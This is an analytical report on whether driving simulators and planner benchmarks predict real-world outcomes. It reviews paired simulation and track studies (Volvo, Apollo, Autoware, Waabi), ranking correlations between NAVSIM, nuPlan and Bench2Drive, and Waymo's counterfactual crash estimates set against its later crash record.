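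All the road data also came from one driving system. A new release might depend on image details that the old one ignored, so a developer can't assume that the correlation will carry over. Checking requires new pairs of simulated and road drives, though fewer drives than a full road test.

Simulated braking can also correlate highly with real braking and still be seriously wrong. If a simulated car always braked 25% harder than the real one, the correlation between their braking would be exactly 1. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the real one brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the simulated one at 5. The simulated car stops in 22.5 metres and the real one in 28.1, so only the real car would hit an obstacle 25 metres ahead.

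Volvo Cars found acceleration differences of about this size. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Fei, Andersson and Tingberg ran the same driving software in Volvo's simulator and on a Swedish test track. In one test, the car approached a stationary target at 70 kilometres per hour. In another, a slower vehicle cut in and then braked. In a third, a vehicle ahead changed lanes on a bend, revealing a stationary vehicle further ahead.

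The car's simulated speed had a correlation of 0.99 with its speed on the track in every run, with errors below 10%. The correlations for acceleration were mostly above 0.9, but the errors ranged from about 15% to 37% of the typical acceleration on the track. The largest error came from the test with the hidden vehicle, in which two of the four track runs had not gone well.

Fei and colleagues made the match easier by adjusting the simulated scenarios to fit what had happened on the track and by giving the software an idealised list of nearby objects instead of realistic sensor data. They also set the simulated sensors' range to the distance at which the real car had detected the target. These choices were reasonable for testing planning and braking, but they meant the simulations could not test whether the car would notice an obstacle in time.

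### Simulated failures repeated on a track

A developer concerned with safety may care less about the car's exact path than about whether a test that is unsafe in the simulator is also unsafe in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

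Researchers varied a pedestrian's timing in 1,294 simulated cases, about 2% of which were unsafe. They then chose seven cases to repeat on a test track, using a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

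Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in the simulator, five (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. For cases that were safe in the simulator, 93.3% of the track runs were safe. Both percentages are very uncertain. The eight runs came from only two cases, and even if they were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

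The simulator was clearly useful for finding faults, which supports Koopman's view of what simulators are good for. About one simulated case in 50 was unsafe. The team tested two of these unsafe cases on a track, and had five unsafe runs and a collision in about half a day.

The safe results are less reassuring than 93.3% suggests, because about 1,268 of the 1,294 simulated cases were safe. If only 2% of those were unsafe in reality, the simulator would have missed about 25 dangerous cases, nearly as many as the 26 or so it found. Fifteen track runs are far too few to rule this out. The one unsafe run among them was a near miss. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

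Results on the track also varied between runs of the same case. In one failing case, the car hit the dummy on the first run and stayed more than 6 metres away on the fourth. In a case that was safe in the simulator, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since staff had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. A fair comparison therefore needs repeated runs both in the simulator and on the track, which takes a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day to complete around 25 runs.

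Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual movements to separate timing errors from faults in the simulator. They measured the worst deviation between paths in position or time, counting one metre the same as one second. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this measure. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator introduced some randomness. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

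In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least one second. Poor planning caused four of the other five unsafe runs, in which the car switched between giving way and going first. In the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Simulation with Volvo's idealised sensors could have exposed the planning and prediction faults but not the detection failure that caused the crash. The simulator and the January 2019 version of Apollo are both old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

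### Autoware at Michigan's test track

The University of Michigan tested another open-source driving system, Autoware, in simulation and in a real car at its Mcity track. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that Autoware passed 6 of 14 simulated scenarios, such as car-following and an unprotected left turn. It failed a scenario if it collided in any run. In a separate simulation of whole laps in traffic, it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate the team used for comparison.

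To get enough crashes, the team made dangerous manoeuvres by other road users much more frequent than in real traffic, and gave each resulting crash a smaller weight. A crash that followed from a manoeuvre made 1,000 times as frequent counted as a thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the crash rate therefore depends on the traffic model behind these weights. Among simulated human drivers, the model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. But the team had used the same Michigan data to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so this agreement was not an independent test of the model.

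For the track tests, the team ran Autoware in a real Lincoln on the same route. The other vehicles were virtual, and the team sent the software their exact positions, bypassing the car's perception system. They observed "a variety of crash events, consistent with the simulation testing results", but gave no crash rate or other figure for the track. In the one example they described, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it.

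This shows that at least some simulated failures also occur when the software controls a real car. It does not show whether the cameras and lidar would have detected the other vehicle, or whether real drivers behave like the virtual ones, because those parts were the same in both tests. Comparing crash rates would have been feasible, since at 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, Autoware should crash about ten times in 3,300 miles of ordinary virtual traffic, which a single test car can drive. For a system as safe as a human driver, the same comparison would take more than 3 million miles.

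The team ran only two of the 14 scenarios on the track, using a Tesla with its driver-assistance software instead of Autoware. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but nobody had tested its software in the simulator, so the 14 scenarios were not part of a paired test.

The pass/fail results in simulation also changed between versions of the assessment. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) again reported 6 passes out of 14, but not the same six. Autoware now passed when another vehicle cut in or drifted over from the next lane, both of which it had failed in 2025. It now failed the unprotected left turn and the roundabout merge, both of which it had passed. The number of test cases had changed for three of these four scenarios, but the roundabout test had 40 cases in both versions, and Autoware went from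 no failures to collisions in 6.67% of runs.

### Waabi's realism score

Waabi's figure of 99.7% comes from a more complete kind of paired test than Michigan's. According to Urtasun, each simulated run starts from the recording of a real drive and usually lasts tens of seconds. The software receives simulated sensor data, and the other road users react to it. Errors in the sensors, the truck's movements, computing delays and traffic can therefore all affect the result. Waabi turns the gap between the two paths into a score:

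realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to, which makes the score hard to interpret. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a simulated truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.5 metres from its real position on average and still score 99.7%. An error of that size along the road is harmless when the gap ahead is 60 metres, but a sideways error could put part of the truck in the next lane.

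Averaging over scenarios can hide larger failures, just as total hard braking hid different causes in Urtasun's own example. Suppose a simulator reproduces 99 drives perfectly, but in the hundredth the real truck brakes for an obstacle and the simulated one doesn't, giving a relative distance of 30%. The overall score would still be 99.7%, even though a safety engineer would want to know about that one drive.

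Waabi has not published the number of scenarios, the spread of scores or any results for near-crashes. It shows five examples, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, in which a truck changes lanes, takes an exit or makes room for merging traffic. These examples support the claim that the simulator reproduces ordinary motorway driving, but they and the average score cannot establish that it reproduces emergencies. Urtasun nevertheless calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real-world driving.

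### When simulators disagree

The choice of simulator can change a test's result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies on differences between simulation and reality. They cite several experiments in which simulators testing the same driver-assistance system gave results that differed from each other and from reality. If two simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, so testing in both can expose an error without a road test. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same thing, such as spray from a wet road.

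A simulator can create false confidence by missing a real failure, or raise false alarms by producing failures that would not happen on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. A simulator that makes pedestrians easier to detect than they really are may reduce false alarms but increase false confidence, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to choose between simulators.

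About 76% of the 235 studies tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving, and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. However, only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Without several of these measures, it is difficult to tell whether more realistic images also make test results more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even studies with several measures don't necessarily show which differences caused a wrong test result.

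Interviews with engineers suggest that companies have no agreed method for this check either. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The study did not count how often the companies compare simulated drives with real ones. The engineers judged a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They combined simulation with closed-course and road tests, but reported no established way of deciding when scenarios were realistic enough. Some said engineering experience, time and resources influenced how much they tested.

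One engineer described another difference between simulated and real drives, which improving the simulated world would not fix. Developers often have to compress and convert a neural network before it can run on a car's computer, and the converted version may behave differently or respond more slowly. If the simulator runs the original network on a powerful server, it is not testing quite the same software that the real car uses.

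### What pairs of near-crashes would add

The paired tests support treating simulation as one part of a safety case. Sim2Val gives good reason to believe that a neural simulator can reproduce ordinary driving well enough to save a lot of road testing, provided that road data is used to correct the simulated results. The track tests show that simulators can find real faults. But none of these studies shows that when a car handles an emergency safely in simulation, it would usually do so on the road, and a developer would need to know that before using simulation as its main proof of safety. Better paired tests could strengthen the case for relying on simulation, but they would not answer Koopman's objection about hazards that nobody thought of, because they cover only situations that someone has met or staged.

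Near-crashes are a much harder test of a simulator than lane changes because small errors can reverse the outcome. At 10 metres per second, a simulated car that detects a pedestrian 0.2 seconds later than the real car did will stop 2 metres farther along. If the real car stopped 1 metre short of the pedestrian, the simulated one would hit them. Nobody would notice the same delay during a lane change on an empty road.

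Driverless fleets could supply suitable data. When a driverless car brakes hard for a cyclist and avoids a crash, its recording shows how the event ended without a safety driver intervening. The developer could rebuild the event in simulation, start the same software several seconds before the conflict and run it many times. The developer should report how often the simulated car crashed, when it detected the cyclist, how hard it braked and how close it came. The comparison would also need real crashes and track tests with dummies, since avoided crashes alone could not show whether the simulator misses collisions.

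The number of pairs needed is manageable. Suppose a developer takes 300 emergencies that end safely in the simulator, stages them on a track and has no collisions. By the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to miles without a death, the developer could then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the simulator's safe results are wrong. At the pace of the California tests, 300 runs would take about 12 half-days on the track, plus setup time. The result would apply only to emergencies like those in the sample and to software that behaves similarly. It would still help in judging Waymo's counterfactual simulations, which start when a safety driver takes over and so have no real ending to compare with.

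## Whether benchmark scores put driving systems in the right order

A score that nobody can convert into a crash rate may still help a developer choose between two systems, provided the higher-scoring one drives better. Research groups use public benchmarks to make such comparisons, running their systems on the same test and publishing the results on a leaderboard. Most entries are planners, which choose the car's path. Researchers have often compared rankings from different benchmarks, and how well two rankings agree depends heavily on what each benchmark measures.

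### Closeness to a recorded path

Early open-loop evaluations scored a model by how closely it matched a human or expert driver. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested whether such scores identified the models that drove well. They trained 45 models to steer a simulated car in CARLA and measured each model's steering error on recorded drives. They then had each model drive in an unfamiliar simulated town and counted its completed trips. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39.

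Two models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief, large error in a turn can cause a crash but hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data included images from two cameras pointing left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it drifts off course, so they test whether the model can recover.

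Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that open-loop and closed-loop tests could rank planners in nearly opposite orders. They used nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. Its open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, progress and comfort in a 15-second simulated drive.

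| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Between the open-loop and closed-loop scores of these six planners, it is −0.77. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it cannot react to other road users. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than 20 years old, had the worst open-loop score but beat every learned planner in closed loop.

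The team won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with an early version of PDM-Hybrid, which scores well on both open-loop and closed-loop tests. PDM-Hybrid takes the first two seconds of each plan from PDM-Closed and uses a neural network to correct the rest. nuPlan's controller follows only the first two seconds, so the network raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), who describe nuPlan in *Towards learning-based planning*, warn that its closed-loop ranking may unfairly favour the Intelligent Driver Model because the simulated traffic follows a similar rule. In Dauner and colleagues' results, the model scored 77 in reactive traffic and 76 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded paths, which suggests that the advantage was small. The type of traffic mattered more for the human driver, whose recorded drive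 scored just above PDM-Closed in replayed traffic (94 to 93) but well below it in reactive traffic (80 to 92).

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) reduced the average path error on nuScenes by about 20% with a small network that used no camera images but did use the path the human driver had just taken. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed that path from the inputs, which left little more than the car's speed, acceleration and a command such as "left". The average error was still only 0.35 metres. Two well-known camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they could also use the car's own motion.

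The difference appeared when the team checked how often each model planned a path across a kerb. The model without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. When the team gave VAD blank images, its planned paths hardly changed. A ranking by path error therefore could not show whether a system used its cameras to plan.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM gives a planner one moment from a real drive and scores the safety and progress of its next four seconds in traffic that does not react to it. Wang and colleagues at Bosch asked whether planners with high NAVSIM scores also get high driving scores on Bench2Drive's closed-loop routes.

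They first tested the older measure, path error, on results for seven systems taken from *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score. A good predictor would give a value close to −1, because smaller errors should go with higher scores. The seven pairs in their table give about −0.14, and even the sign depends on one system, TCP, which had both the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP the correlation is +0.37, meaning that systems that strayed further from the recorded path tended to score higher.

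The NAVSIM score for one scene is:

NAVSIM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time margin before a possible collision, C whether the ride is comfortable, and EP how much progress it makes. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a serious collision or a path off the road reduces the score to zero. A car that passes every check scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92 if it makes 80% of the possible progress, and still scores 7/12 = 0.58 if it makes none. NAVSIM averages the scores across scenes and reports the result out of 100.

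Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 systems, of which eight had both a NAVSIM score and a driving score.

| System | Collision measure (NC) | Progress (EP) | NAVSIM score (rank) | Driving score (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 (1) | 83.02 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 (2) | 89.15 (1) | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 (3) | 66.77 (5) | 4 |
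| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 (4) | 76.15 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 (5) | 73.86 (4) | 1 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 (6) | 61.71 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 (7) | 59.95 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 (8) | 45.81 (8) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n systems and a difference d between each system's two ranks, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × 63) = 0.905

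This matches the published figure of 0.90. Both benchmarks put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. Among the separate parts of the score, progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, staying on the drivable area 0.71, the time gap 0.59 and collisions only 0.45.

SafeDrive appears in two of the three reversed pairs. It scored best of the eight on collisions but fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly lowers a planner's score only slightly over four seconds, but on a longer route the car might miss a green light and run out of time.

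Their figures fit this explanation poorly. The Bench2Drive scoring rules they used for these eight systems report slow driving separately from the driving score and allow more time. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, both of which overtook it. SafeDrive may instead have had trouble with traffic that reacts, or with its own errors building up along a route. Wang and colleagues do not list the infractions for which SafeDrive lost points, so the cause is uncertain. Chance is a less likely explanation, because a single model's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive was 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

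The low correlation for collisions, 0.45, is also hard to interpret, because six of the eight systems have collision measures between 98.1 and 98.6 and tiny differences determine most of the order. Wang and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises to 0.67.

When scores are close to 100, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in safety. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's score of 99.5 corresponds to 61 collisions in 12,146 test cases. A score one point lower would mean about 182 collisions, three times as many, if each collision loses all the credit for its test case.

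### How far eight systems can be trusted

Even if the eight systems were a random sample, the true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.98. The range is 0.31 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for collisions, and these two overlap too much to establish that progress is the better predictor. Wang and colleagues also found that simpler formulas, including the sum of DAC and EP, gave the same correlation as the full NAVSIM score, but eight systems are too few to show which formula is best.

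The sample was also not random, because it contains only systems whose developers chose to publish results on both benchmarks, and developers have little reason to publish bad results. Developers also choose which systems to compare with their own. Kim and colleagues reported that SafeDrive had the best driving score among the systems they compared, 3.31 points ahead of DriveTransformer, but four of the eight systems in the Bosch table scored higher than SafeDrive.

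Part of the high correlation comes from including weak systems such as UniAD, which ranks last on both benchmarks. Among the five systems with the best NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. A buyer would usually choose between systems like these, and the top NAVSIM system was not the best on Bench2Drive.

Systems also differ in their cameras, network size and training data, so a higher score need not reflect a better planning method. A ranking may be more reliable when these are the same. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report that found that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as training data and computing power grew. This relationship did not hold between families.

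### A planner that could not see the traffic

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested whether a planner needs to see the traffic to do well on NAVSIM. They replaced the leading camera-based planner DrivoR's view of the scene with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. That information could show that there was a crossing ahead, and perhaps that the street was usually busy, but not whether anyone was crossing at the time.

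With memories but no cameras, DrivoR scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The version with only memories would rank above five of the eight systems in the Bosch table, although it could not see any vehicles or pedestrians.

The car's starting speed and acceleration explain part of this result. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner could keep braking without seeing the light. The planner also drove more cautiously where its memories indicated heavy traffic, which helped because a slow car encounters few hazards in four seconds. It scored 98.3 on the collision measure, slightly below DrivoR's 99.0, while its progress fell from 90.0 to 86.0.

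The same change did much more damage on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, another closed-loop simulator. Löwens and colleagues attribute this mainly to closed-loop driving and harder situations. The Bosch correlation of 0.90 therefore holds for a group of planners that can all perceive their surroundings. It could stop holding if developers began tuning their planners to NAVSIM's shortcuts.

### Testing recovery without a full simulation

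Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced pseudo-simulation, the method behind NAVSIM's second version, in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. It is meant to capture some of what closed-loop tests measure, but with less computation. The planner first proposes a four-second path from a real recorded moment, as before. It then starts again from several positions around the place where the human driver ended up. The team rendered the camera images for these positions in advance, using a neural reconstruction.

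The final score multiplies the first result by a weighted average of the later ones. Each later result has a weight proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²), where x is the distance in metres between its starting position and the end of the planner's own path, and σ² = 0.1. Closer starting positions therefore count more. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 at first, then 0.5 from a position 0.3 metres from its endpoint and 1.0 from another 0.8 metres away. The nearer position has about 94% of the weight, so the final score is 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48. The planner handled the original scene well, but its poor recovery from a small deviation nearly halves its score.

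Cao and colleagues compared this score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. Computing the score took about 13 runs of each planner per scene instead of 80. Distance from the recorded path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

Eighty-three planners is a much larger sample than eight, but all of them were variants of five basic designs. They also received exact object positions instead of images, so the 0.89 doesn't measure whether the rendered images are good enough. To test the images, the team ran a camera-based planner on real and rendered versions of the same views. It scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on the rendered ones. At the shifted positions, its score fell to 44.2.

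Two more recent results show the method's limits. Löwens and colleagues found that their planner with memories also scored nearly as well as DrivoR on NAVSIM's second version. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of closed-loop drives on their BridgeSim platform and found that the correlation with open-loop results fell sharply once a drive lasted longer than the planner's plan. Two four-second stages may therefore be too short to predict a drive of several minutes.

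### Small vehicles in the real world

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared open-loop measures with simulated and physical driving. It first tested 82 models in CARLA on 36 routes averaging about 1.5 kilometres. One of the better measures from the 2018 study, which counts steering errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score. Another, which checks only whether the model steers left, right or straight, had a correlation of 0.22. In the simpler 2018 test, both had correlations of about 0.65 with completed trips.

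Aich and colleagues raised the correlation with the driving score to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model's uncertainty was high. They measured uncertainty by running each model several times with random parts of its network switched off and checking how much its outputs varied.

The physical tests used a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian walkway and a small robot on a level indoor floor. The car's route had five turns and three crossing pedestrians, and the robot's had traffic lights and moving toys. The new measure predicted the robot's performance best. On the car's longer routes, the new measure best predicted completed trips, but an ordinary average of steering and speed errors predicted the driving score better.

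These tests show that open-loop measures can give some information about physical driving, and that the best measure may depend on the setting. The tests are weak evidence about cars on public roads, because those cars are much heavier, have far more sensors and drive among other traffic. Aich and colleagues leave tests with full-size vehicles to future work.

### Planners in staged near-crashes

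A ranking from ordinary driving may also not hold in emergencies. Ljungbergh and colleagues examined this with NeuroNCAP, which edits real nuScenes scenes so that the car will crash within about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. They tested UniAD and VAD, which had both done well on nuScenes. Each can use an extra step that adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects.

| Planner | All near-crashes | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Vehicle from the side |
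|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without the extra step | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD without the extra step | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with the extra step | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with the extra step | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The figures show how often each planner crashed. The braking rule drives at a constant speed and brakes if an object is less than two seconds ahead. Using UniAD's detections, it avoided most stationary vehicles, so the detections were good enough for a simple rule and UniAD's learned planner was the weak part. The rule never avoided the oncoming or crossing vehicles, but it reduced the impact speed.

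The order of the two systems also changed. On real images from the same 14 recordings, VAD's planned paths were slightly closer to the human driver's. In the simulator, UniAD as released crashed less often than VAD (68.7% compared with 92.5%) because only UniAD's developers had included the extra step. When both systems had the step, VAD crashed less often.

Poor rendering is unlikely to explain most of these crashes. On the original recordings, UniAD's path error after three seconds was 1.16 metres with real images and 1.24 metres with rendered ones. In the edited scenes, both systems usually detected the threatening vehicle at the distances that mattered most. However, nobody has staged the same near-crashes with real cars running UniAD and VAD, so the crash percentages have not been checked against real driving.

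### From leaderboards to roads

None of these studies compares a CARLA, nuPlan, Bench2Drive or NAVSIM leaderboard with road outcomes for the same systems. Apart from the tests with small vehicles, all these rankings compare one simulator or dataset with another. Even if NAVSIM agrees with Bench2Drive, both may still put systems in the wrong order for real streets. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues called for a similar study with physical vehicles, and Cao and colleagues state that they do not claim any correlation with real-world deployment. Sim2Val included real road tests of only one driving system, so it could not test a ranking.

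The main obstacle is probably that the groups on leaderboards have no fleets, and the companies with fleets have little reason to enter. A robotaxi's software is built for its own cameras, lidar and maps. To enter a CARLA benchmark, a company would have to adapt or retrain it for artificial images. On nuPlan, it would have to leave out perception, because the benchmark supplies exact object positions. Either way, the benchmark would test a different system from the one on the road. The company could also be embarrassed by a poor score, and would do little to satisfy a regulator with a good one.

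Moving a system from a leaderboard to the road is just as difficult. Li and colleagues, who developed Hydra-NeXt, call the gap between simulation and reality the biggest challenge in putting a simulator-trained model into a real car. Openpilot, which Gao and colleagues tested on HUGSIM, is a rare example of software with benchmark results that people also use on real roads. But it is a driver-assistance system, so any crash record would also reflect the human supervising it.

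Checking a simulator's ranking directly against crash rates would take a lot of driving. If one fleet had 1 injury crash per million miles and another had 1.5, each would have to drive about 78 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A ranking would need several companies with that much mileage on similar roads. A closed-track test would be cheaper. Researchers could put several full-size systems through the same staged conflicts on the track and in a public simulator, then check whether the two rankings agree. This would show whether the simulator ranks systems correctly in those conflicts, but not whether it does so in everyday traffic.

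## Whether simulated crash estimates matched later crash records

Waymo published simulated crash results before it ran a large driverless service, so those results can be checked against its later crash record. In one study, the company estimated which crashes its safety drivers had prevented in 2019. In another, it replayed fatal crashes with its software in place of a human driver.

### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

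*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) applied counterfactual simulation to Waymo's disengagements. The study covered 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars drove in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour.

For each disengagement, the simulation started from the car's recorded position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The driving software then processed the recorded sensor data, and the simulator calculated where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. Waymo used the software version the car had been running at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

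The analysts then compared the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If two paths overlapped at the same moment, a collision was possible but not certain, because the other road users had been reacting to the safety driver. Schwall and colleagues describe a Waymo car that starts to slow down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car slows down and the car behind hits it because that car still follows its recorded path.

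Where paths overlapped, Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would respond. The modelled person braked or swerved within human limits after a suitable response time. Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near misses. Each model gave only one response to a given situation, so a driver who would have braked in time on nine occasions out of ten probably counted as avoiding the crash every time.

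Waymo used the reaction models only after it had found an overlap, so the models could remove a collision from the results but could not add one in which a distracted driver failed to respond. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some disengagements that looked harmless might have ended in a crash.

If the vehicles still collided, the analysts estimated severity from the type of object, the impact speed and the angle. They counted a front airbag as deployed if the impact would have changed a vehicle's speed by at least 10 miles per hour.

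The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to contact in the simulator. Two of the real contacts happened after a safety driver had taken over and would have been worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
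| Injury possible, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Five of the eight crashes severe enough to deploy airbags occurred only in simulation, so safety drivers had apparently prevented most of the worse crashes. In all eight, another driver had made a mistake or broken a traffic rule. In one of the simulated crashes, a driver came the wrong way late at night. Waymo's car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The analysts assumed that this driver was impaired or very tired and would not react. If they had modeled an alert driver, the crash might not have been counted.

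### Fewer airbag crashes but more minor contacts

The table compares these results with later driverless driving. The comparisons were calculated for this report from Waymo's figures and were not published by Waymo. Because crash counts vary by chance, each rate has a 95% Poisson interval, the range of true rates that fit the number of crashes reasonably well. For example, eight crashes in 6.165 million miles are consistent with a true average of 3.5 to 15.8 crashes over that distance, or 0.56 to 2.56 per million miles.

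| Events | 2020 study, actual and simulated | Later driverless driving |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 8, or 1.30 per million miles (0.56 to 2.56) | About 28 in 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, or 0.30 per million (0.20 to 0.44) |
| All contacts | 47, or 7.6 per million miles (5.6 to 10.1) | 20 in the first million miles (12.2 to 30.9) |

Used as a forecast, the 2020 study's estimates would have been more than four times the actual figure for airbag crashes and less than half the actual figure for contacts. The intervals do not overlap in either row, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

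Waymo's human benchmark for airbag crashes in Phoenix is 1.32 per million miles, almost the same as the 2020 rate of 1.30. The 2020 data therefore gave no reason to expect the driverless cars to have fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, although the interval around that rate was wide enough to allow a much better or much worse result. The driverless cars later had 77% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers.

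Better software could explain much of this improvement. The 2020 figure describes software from 2019, while the Phoenix record runs to June 2026 and consists mostly of recent driving. The simulator may also have overestimated the danger. Counting only the three actual airbag crashes gives a rate of 0.49 per million miles (0.10 to 1.42), which is closer to the later 0.30 than the combined rate is. But the simulated crashes may still have been realistic, because later software may have avoided the conflicts that safety drivers had to resolve in 2019.

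The mix of crash types also changed. Five of the eight airbag-level crashes in the 2020 study involved a vehicle crossing or turning into the Waymo car's path, and four of those five were simulated. In Waymo's record for all cities through June 2026, only 12 of 79 airbag crashes were at intersections, while 34 were front-to-rear. The categories do not match exactly, but the difference is large. Either the software became much better at intersections or the simulator overestimated the risk there, and the published counts are not enough to determine which.

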